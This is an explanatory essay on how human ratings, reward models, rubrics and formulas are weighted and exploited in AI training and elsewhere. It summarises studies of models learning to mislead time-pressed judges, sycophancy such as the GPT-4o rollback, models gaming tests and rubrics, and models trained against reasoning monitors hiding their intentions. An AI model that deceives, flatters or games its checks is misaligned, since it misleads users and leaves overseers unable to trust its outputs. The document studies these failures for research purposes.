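Two very different situations could produce the overall figure of 71.4%:

- Every pair contains a better report, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time.
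- The experts all agree on 43% of the pairs, and each expert's choice on the other 57% is as good as a coin toss.

In the first situation, a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, and a bigger panel would do better. In the second, no number of experts would settle the coin-toss pairs. In both situations, three experts would be unanimous on about 57% of pairs, so three votes per pair can't distinguish the two. Nine votes per pair could, because five-to-four splits would occur on about 5% of pairs in the first situation and 28% in the second.

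This affects how developers should interpret a reward model's accuracy. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each question, and scores based on those rubrics matched the experts' majority choice on 65.7% of new pairs. They treat 71.4% as the practical ceiling and conclude that little room for improvement remains. That ceiling applies in the second situation, but in the first a model could reach about 92%.

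### Experts and crowdworkers

Many developers hire crowdworkers because experts are expensive. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The judges could also call a tie. The two experts disagreed half the time.

Jha then looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of them and preferred opposite answers on 9.2%. Noise alone could explain much of this, even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. If everyone had the same standard and independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs of judges would still choose opposite answers in about 9% of cases. Comparing two groups of experts in the same way would show how much of the difference comes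 from expertise.

Both groups ranked the six AI models in the same order, because errors on single comparisons largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would change at least one position 86% of the time.

Jha suspects that the choice of group matters more for reward models, which learn from individual verdicts, but did not test this. A reward model also generalises across many similar choices, so random errors should affect it less than a consistent difference between groups. Jha did test three AI judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers somewhat more often than with the experts. A developer who checks such a judge only against crowdworkers will therefore find slightly higher agreement than one who checks it against experts.

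### Experts who can't state their standards

If experts could write down what they look for, a developer could see why they disagree. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model score business proposals the way each of nine experts did. They first adjusted the model using examples of the expert's scores and a description of the expert's background, then added the criteria the expert reported using. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, more accurate for one and no different for the other.

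The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may have been rationalisations. The model may also have been too weak to apply them. It matched the experts' scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness, where a judge needs to know what else is on the market.

The experts weren't entirely consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none had moved by more than a point. (The reported shares are all whole eighths, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.)

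### When disagreement isn't error

Lin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between experts reflects different but reasonable standards. For example, two investors might rate the same proposal differently because one values novelty and the other values its chances of finding customers.

The averaging formula doesn't apply to such differences, because it assumes that every judge is estimating the same true value. In this invented example, ten readers rate three answers to the same question:

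| Answer | Six readers who want brevity | Four readers who want detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Long | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

The short answer wins, though four of the readers dislike it. Recruiting a thousand more readers in the same proportions would make the 6.6 more precise but would not make the answer any better for those who want detail. If the developer had recruited four readers who want brevity and six who want detail, the long answer would have won with 6.2. The mix of raters decides which answer wins, though often nobody chose the mix for that reason.

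A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by giving people different answers. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 and no single default could suit them all, so the company planned to offer several personalities. This works for length and tone, but not for the correct dose of a medicine, where a rater who prefers the wrong answer is mistaken and averaging over independent raters does help.

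Disagreement about research reports probably includes both kinds. Agreement may be higher on law than on the arts because people's standards differ more in the arts, or because legal reports contain more errors that an expert can spot.

### Training on approval

A developer can at least tell that something is wrong when judges disagree. Judges who share a bias agree with each other, so the developer gets no such warning, and a model in training can learn to exploit their shared errors.

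Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early experiment on human judges with two small language models. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run on tests of their own. They earned more for correct judgments.

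For the answers, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of this task and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programs they had too few human judgments to train one. They noticed that the judges usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. They then compared the judges' verdicts before and after training:

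| | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could pass every test the judges thought of.

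The experiment also gives a rough estimate of r for people. The judges' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If two judges' verdicts had only the truth in common, they would correlate at about 0.24 (0.49 squared). The higher observed correlation implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors, so averaging ten such judges would leave more than half of the error variance.

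*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious faults in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had almost no way to learn to answer correctly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

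Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full passages, and had the language model reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. They did not rerun the other two setups or the human judging.

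Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence that when a model can't learn to give correct answers, training it for approval can make it more persuasive, and judges with only a few minutes often won't notice the errors. A developer can easily fix the code that cut off passages, but the same problem could arise without a bug if a task is too hard for both the model and its judges.

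### Why users rate flattery highly

Flattery is a simpler case, because a model can benefit from it without hiding anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

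Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

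The other two experiments used invented conflicts, and the preference for flattering replies was at least as strong. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't protect them from its influence. The results also held after Cheng and colleagues accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

The b in the averaging formula stands for this kind of error. A company that collects a million ratings instead of a thousand will get a more precise average, but that average will still be biased toward flattery.

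The experiments probably overstate the effect of adding flattery to an ordinary answer, because they compared flattering replies with replies that disapproved of what the user had done. They included no neutral replies because participants tended to take those as agreement. All the participants were in the United States.

Developers might reduce the bias by having someone other than the user rate the answer. The AI researcher John Schulman, cited in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. The Reddit readers, who had no stake in the conflicts, were willing to blame the poster. But participants who only imagined being in a conflict still preferred the flattering reply, so a rater who tries hard to see things from the user's side may end up with the user's bias.

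### The GPT-4o release

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined the reward from users' clicks with several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The clicks may have been unrepresentative as well as biased. Lambert points out that people click thumbs-down when frustrated, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

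OpenAI launched the update because its test results and users' reactions were good, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had written guidelines against sycophancy in the model, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

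Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a more critical account based on interviews with current and former employees. They report that users in the trial preferred this version to the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss this sycophancy. If this account is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's description suggests, and managers had more reason to investigate it.

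The version that OpenAI restored also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

### How three testers could beat ten thousand users

The averaging formula shows how a few testers can be more accurate than a large trial. Suppose users overrate a flattering model by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their other errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 10,000 users then has an expected squared error of 100.04, nearly all of it from bias. Now suppose three testers overrate the model by only 2 points, and their other errors have a standard deviation of 12 and a correlation of 0.3. Their average has an expected squared error of about 81, so it is slightly more accurate.

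These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. With a standard deviation of 15, for example, the testers' expected squared error would be about 124. To find out which case applies, a developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test for sycophancy or a survey of the same users a month later. A larger trial isn't enough, because more reactions of the same kind don't reveal the bias they share.

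Whether the users were biased also depends on what they were supposed to be judging. They may have been accurate about which version they enjoyed, and biased only as judges of what OpenAI wanted, which included honest answers and users' longer-term interests. Some users do want a warmer model. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 that August, some complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

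### What one correct warning can show

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules so that concerns about personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative concerns "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The change gives testers more power to stop a launch, but a model that fails a safety test still can't launch just because testers like it. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so that catching the same fault again wouldn't depend on someone's hunch.

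People remember the April warning because the launch went badly, but false alarms could be common. Lambert writes that models that seem odd are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one.

Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 good ones. Then 8 of their 35 warnings are right, or 23%. If launching a harmful update is nine times as bad as delaying a good one, a warning is worth heeding when it has more than a 10% chance of being right, so OpenAI should heed these. If launching a harmful update is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33% and OpenAI should launch anyway. If the testers instead feel uneasy about 72 of the good updates, only 10% of their warnings are right, which is no better than picking updates at random. The testers' correct warning about the April update is consistent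 with all of these cases.

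## What happens to each signal under heavy optimization?

The people in Meehl's comparisons weren't trying to score well on the formulas. Burgess worked out his parole tally from old records, so the prisoners couldn't have tried to raise their scores. In language model training, however, each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well for a bad reason.

Some measures remain good under heavy optimization, and how well a measure holds up depends mainly on what kind of errors it makes. People often cite Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." but it is too sweeping to help a developer choose between signals.

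### Choosing the highest score

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer's score S is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed, and X has mean zero.

Under these conditions, the best prediction of V from S is a straight line with slope Cov(V, S) / Var(S). Because S = V + X and the error is unrelated to the value, Cov(V, S) is simply Var(V), and Var(S) is Var(V) + Var(X). If the average value is μ, an answer with score s has an expected true value of

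μ + (s − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

An answer's expected true value is above average by only a fraction of the amount its score is, and that fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. If true values have a standard deviation of 10 and errors have one of 5, the share is 100/125, or 0.8. An answer that scores 30 points above average is then expected to be worth 24 points more than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result for reward models. The winning score overstates the answer's value, but choosing from more answers still helps.

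If we add a rare fault to this invented example, one answer in 10,000 happens to crash the marking program, which then records the highest possible mark. These answers are otherwise ordinary, worth 50 on average like the rest.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score, no fault | Winner's true value, no fault | Winner's true value, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
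| 100 | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 79 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 84 | 63 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 89 | 50 |

A developer who chooses from 100 answers has a 1% chance of having a crash among them and might never notice the fault. Among 100,000 answers, about ten will be crashes, and the winner is almost certainly one of them. The developer could have done as well by picking an answer at random. Reinforcement learning can reach that point much sooner, because faulty answers become more common once one of them receives the top mark.

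### Why a penalty for straying may not help

The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model is based on KL divergence, which compares how probable each answer is under the old and new models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well this penalty protects against reward errors depends on the errors' tails, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

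If errors in the reward are independent of true value and light-tailed, as normal errors are, then relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lets true value rise without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get an enormous average reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

Suppose the starting model writes an answer with an error of at least 1,000 once in a million tries, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

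Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that would fool one of the models found only modest rewards. These results are mildly reassuring, but the proof for light tails requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. They also point out that training might never find the bad solutions even where they exist.

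One precaution is to cap the reward. A pass-or-fail reward, for example, can't have heavy tails, so a cheating answer never scores higher than a correct one. The cap doesn't help on a problem the model can't solve, where cheating may be the only way to earn any reward.

### Over-optimizing learned preferences

Studying what optimization does to a reward model requires knowing the true value of every answer. Asking people would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by the large one, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the scores from both the large and small reward models.

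The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to it, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n sampling: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

α describes the early gains and β the later damage. Under best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α / (2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. The best-of-n formula was based on results from choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

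Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the earlier derivation a higher score always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell less under heavy optimization. A KL penalty acted only like early stopping, since it didn't improve the true score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues estimate that periodically training a new reward model on fresh comparisons would reduce the later damage but wouldn't remove the effect of ordinary noise.

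Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from reinforcement learning fits those methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true value is

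σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true values, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of the limit by only about 38% if every answer is relevant to every question, and by about 80% if one in a hundred is. A developer should therefore let the model stray further as the data grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

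The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, trained on noiseless choices, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of human raters. Both sets of experiments therefore leave out human raters' own errors. For example, if raters enjoy flattery, a reward model that copies their preferences perfectly will reward it too.

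### How DeepSeek limited its preference reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem while training R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards in detail.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards based only on fixed rules. The rewards gave equal weight to correct answers and to using the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

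R1 went through more stages of training, the last of which had 1,700 steps. In that stage, fixed rules still supplied the reward for mathematics, coding and logic, and the model also earned a reward for keeping to one language. Reward models scored its answers to general requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek added the general requests and these reward models only for the final 400 steps, because it had found that using the reward models for longer could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows the helpfulness reward rising as the model gets worse at programming contest problems.

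DeepSeek kept reward models out of reinforcement learning on the reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues explain that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power. (The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in August 2024, in a post that Willison (2024) quotes: developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the reward.)

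The preferences in the helpfulness data came from an earlier DeepSeek model, not from people. DeepSeek had it judge each pair of answers four times, kept only clear preferences, and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. These precautions reduce noise and length bias, but the model trained on this signal still exploited a flaw in it.

The graph covers a single run, so it doesn't show that 400 steps is best. Using the signal briefly seems to have done little harm. During the last stage, R1's score on one benchmark of user preferences rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its programming contest rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. That stage also included more training on programming, which could have hidden some damage.

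### Gaming a test

A model can't flatter a program that runs tests, but it may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model on coding tasks that allowed this. They evaluated it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards, but it rose only slightly on two other sets.

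They also tried teaching the model good principles first, including a rule never to game an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Adding a reward for following the principles, as judged by an AI, didn't reduce the cheating. AI monitors caught a smaller share of this model's cheating than of the original model's. The early training had some lasting benefit, since the model cheated less on written tasks that looked nothing like the coding ones.

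Khursheed and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with exploitable tests, so the 38% doesn't measure how often commercial models cheat. They suggest, but didn't test, that rewards like these could be one factor in recent incidents that METR and Anthropic reported, in which models broke rules they knew.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors caught far more cheating than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the model to satisfy the monitor, it learned to hide its intentions. A judge that only flags problems can therefore stay useful longer than one whose verdicts become part of the reward. Developers who want to rely on expert reviewers have a reason to keep some of them out of training.

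Measured outcomes vary widely in how many flaws a model can exploit. A model can find very few in a set of several independent proof checkers, but many in program tests that cover few cases. MONA removes the incentive only for exploits that take more than one step.

### Gaming a rubric

A model trained with a rubric can exploit both the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria and whatever the criteria leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's decisions.

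Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to the judge, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or was just on the right topic. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

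A better judge didn't fix the omissions. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

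The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. No people judged the answers, so the panel could have missed some of the same flaws as the judges.

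This result weakens the case for combining ratings by a fixed rule. Dawes didn't need precise weights because good qualities usually went together in the people he studied. Training can break that connection by increasing whatever the rubric counts at the expense of other qualities. A rubric that works well for grading answers may therefore become unreliable once a model trains on it.

Researchers are trying several remedies:

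- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses exact checks where possible and shows the AI judge only the material it needs for each criterion.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how models discover them. It lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the usual tricks.

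Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that is easy to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. Normally this gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward continued to rise.

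### What theories of pay imply

Economists have studied a similar problem in paying people. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. A programmer might earn a bonus for passing tests, for example, while the employer also wants readable code. In a simple version, where the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

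B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, B₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured work is worth, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both $10 and k is 0.6, the best bonus is $4. If k is 1, there should be no bonus. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be more than $10.

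The basic logic carries over to training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't have to want anything. But a model doesn't get tired, so the goals it is trained on compete for other reasons. An answer can't be both exhaustive and brief, so a reward for completeness should be modest unless something else rewards brevity. Correctness in a proof hardly competes with politeness, so there is little reason to weaken the reward for correctness.

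A model's habits from earlier training are like the work people do without a bonus, and a long enough run can wear them away. Holmström and Milgrom would lower the bonus when the measure is noisy, because workers dislike unpredictable pay. That risk has no real equivalent in AI training, where noise mostly just slows the model's learning.

Unlike halving a bonus, halving every reward changes nothing under DeepSeek's method. The method compares each answer with others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. To weaken one signal, a developer has to reduce its weight relative to the others or, as DeepSeek did, train on it for fewer steps.

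In 1994 George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy asked how a manager's opinion could correct a flawed measure. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the firm's value but raises the measured result by m, which averages 1 and varies from day to day. The worker knows each day's m and the manager doesn't. A worker paid only on the measure works too hard on days when it is easy to move and too little on the others. If the manager also pays a bonus b for each unit of real value, the best bonus on the measure is

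(1 − b) / E[m²]

If m is 0.2 on half the days and 1.8 on the rest, E[m²] is 1.64. The best bonus on the measure is then 0.61 when b, the weight on the manager's opinion, is 0, and 0.30 when b is 0.5. The ideal would be to set b to 1 and ignore the measure. In the economists' model, limited trust prevents this, because no court can make a manager pay for work that only the manager and the worker can assess.

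In training, a program delivers the reward automatically, so that obstacle disappears. But the model also assumes that the manager sees the worker's real contribution and that the worker can't influence the assessment. This assumption fails in training because an AI system can learn what impresses its judges. The argument for correcting a measure with human judgment is therefore strongest early in training, or when the judges spend enough time on each case to be hard to fool.

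Spot checks are another way to use judgment. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, one AI system solves problems and another decides which answers to audit. If a persuasive wrong answer gains the solver Ω, and the reward for passing an audit exceeds the reward for failing one by D, honesty pays when

chance of an audit × D > Ω

With Ω at 1 and D at 5, auditing slightly more than one answer in five is enough. But the auditor is also in training, and it loses reward for unnecessary audits. As the solver improves, auditing loses more reward than it earns, so the auditor checks fewer answers and the wrong ones return. Agarwal and colleagues countered this by adjusting both systems' rewards throughout training, which reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52% in a small model. Human review could become rarer in the same way, because a company that rarely catches a bad answer will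 be tempted to stop paying for reviews.

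## How mixtures of judgment and formula have performed outside AI

An employer who bases pay partly on a measured result and partly on a manager's opinion has to decide how to weight them. If nobody is gaming either one, the best weights depend on how large the errors in the measure and the opinion are, and how many of those errors they share. Companies, schools and hospitals have combined judgment with formulas in several ways, with very different results.

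### How much weight each signal deserves

Suppose a judge and a measure both estimate the same true value. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent, with variances v_J for the judge and v_M for the measure. If the judge gets a weight of w and the measure gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

w² × v_J + (1 − w)² × v_M

which is lowest when

w = (1/v_J) / (1/v_J + 1/v_M)

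Each signal's weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of its error variance. If v_J is 1 and v_M is 0.25, the inverses are 1 and 4, so the judge gets a weight of 0.2 and the measure gets 0.8. The expected error falls from 0.25 for the measure alone to 0.20 for the two combined.

A much noisier judge is still worth consulting, but only at a low weight. Equal weights would raise the error to 0.31, which is worse than ignoring the judge. When errors are independent, equal weights beat using the better signal alone only if the worse signal's error variance is less than three times the better signal's.

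Suppose the measure is also off by 1 every time, in an unknown direction, so nobody can correct for it. Its expected squared error rises to 0.25 + 1², or 1.25, which replaces v_M in the formula. The judge's best weight rises to 1.25 / 2.25, or about 0.56. The judge is as noisy as before but gets more weight because averaging the measure with a judge who doesn't share its bias reduces that bias.

Shared errors reduce what the judge can add. If the two signals' errors have a covariance of c, the judge's best weight is

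w = (v_M − c) / (v_J + v_M − 2c)

In the original example, without the bias, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors lowers the judge's weight to about 0.11 and leaves the combined error at 0.24, barely better than the measure alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge should get no weight.

With the best weights, a combination of judgment and formula does at least as well as the better of the two, because the other can be given a weight of zero. If a real combination does worse, the cause is how the two were combined, not the second opinion itself.

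### Averaging managers and models

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. In all five, combining the two forecasts worked better than using either alone. The combined forecast's R², the share of the variation in results that it explained, was on average 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better single forecast.

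Blattberg and Hoch proposed a rule of thumb of 50% model and 50% manager. It requires no estimate of anyone's error variance, and it works well when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Both conditions probably held in their study, since the models were simple and managers often know about things like an upcoming promotion. The rule would work poorly for Burgess's parolees or Kuncel's job applicants, where the experts seldom knew much that improved on the formula.

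### Letting managers adjust the forecast

In many companies, managers see the formula's forecast and adjust it as they like, instead of making a separate one. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

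An earlier working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives separate results for three manufacturers and a retailer. The errors below are medians, as a percentage of actual sales:

| Adjustments | Number | Formula's error | Error after adjustment | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
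| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The medians do not show how bad some of the forecasts were. When manufacturers adjusted forecasts upward, their average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6% because a few of the changes were far too large.

Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism. Managers expected too much from good news, such as a promotion, and if anything reacted too little to bad news. Staff at the retailer also often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. Someone who expects to sell 100 may enter 120 because running out would be embarrassing. That could be a sensible amount to stock, but it is wrong as a forecast.

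The retailer's formula was also weak. Assuming that each week's sales would equal the previous week's would have been more accurate than both the formula and the adjusted forecasts. Some of the successful adjustments may therefore have corrected errors that a better formula would have avoided, without using any special knowledge of the market.

Fildes and colleagues tested several remedies on later data, including Blattberg and Hoch's rule of averaging the formula's forecast with the adjusted one, which halves every adjustment. At the retailer, this would have reduced the average error of upward-adjusted forecasts from 47.7% to 38.5%, but ignoring the adjustments would have reduced it to 30.3%. For downward adjustments, halving them would have raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%.

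The retailer's best results came from using past forecasts to estimate how much weight to give the formula and the managers' changes, with separate weights for upward and downward changes. This gave errors of 27.4% and 18.9%. The managers' changes contained useful information, but working out how far to trust them required a record of earlier changes.

Judgment has a better record in forecasting the whole economy. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared economic models' forecasts before and after the models' users adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions.

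### Allowing only small changes

An organisation might limit the damage that free adjustment can do by letting people change a formula's answer only slightly. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers, even a little.

In *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues tested whether such changes also improve accuracy. Students predicted the first-year grades of five university applicants from school grades, an admission test and personal statements. In the first study, 150 students could adjust a statistical model's predictions as much as they wanted. In the second, 192 students could make only limited adjustments. In both studies, the model's own predictions were better than the students' under every procedure.

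The students were still more willing to use a procedure that let them adjust the predictions or choose the weights than one that gave them no say. Letting people make limited adjustments may therefore be worthwhile even if the adjustments make the predictions no better, or slightly worse, because people might otherwise ignore the predictions.

A cap on how far people can adjust a formula's answer limits the benefits as well as the harm. If a formula is wrong by 10 points and a manager may change its answer by up to 2, the squared error can rise from 100 to 144 or fall to 64. That limit is sensible for hunches, but it would let Meehl's observer, who knows the professor has a broken leg, lower the predicted chance that the professor goes to the cinema only from 90% to 88%.

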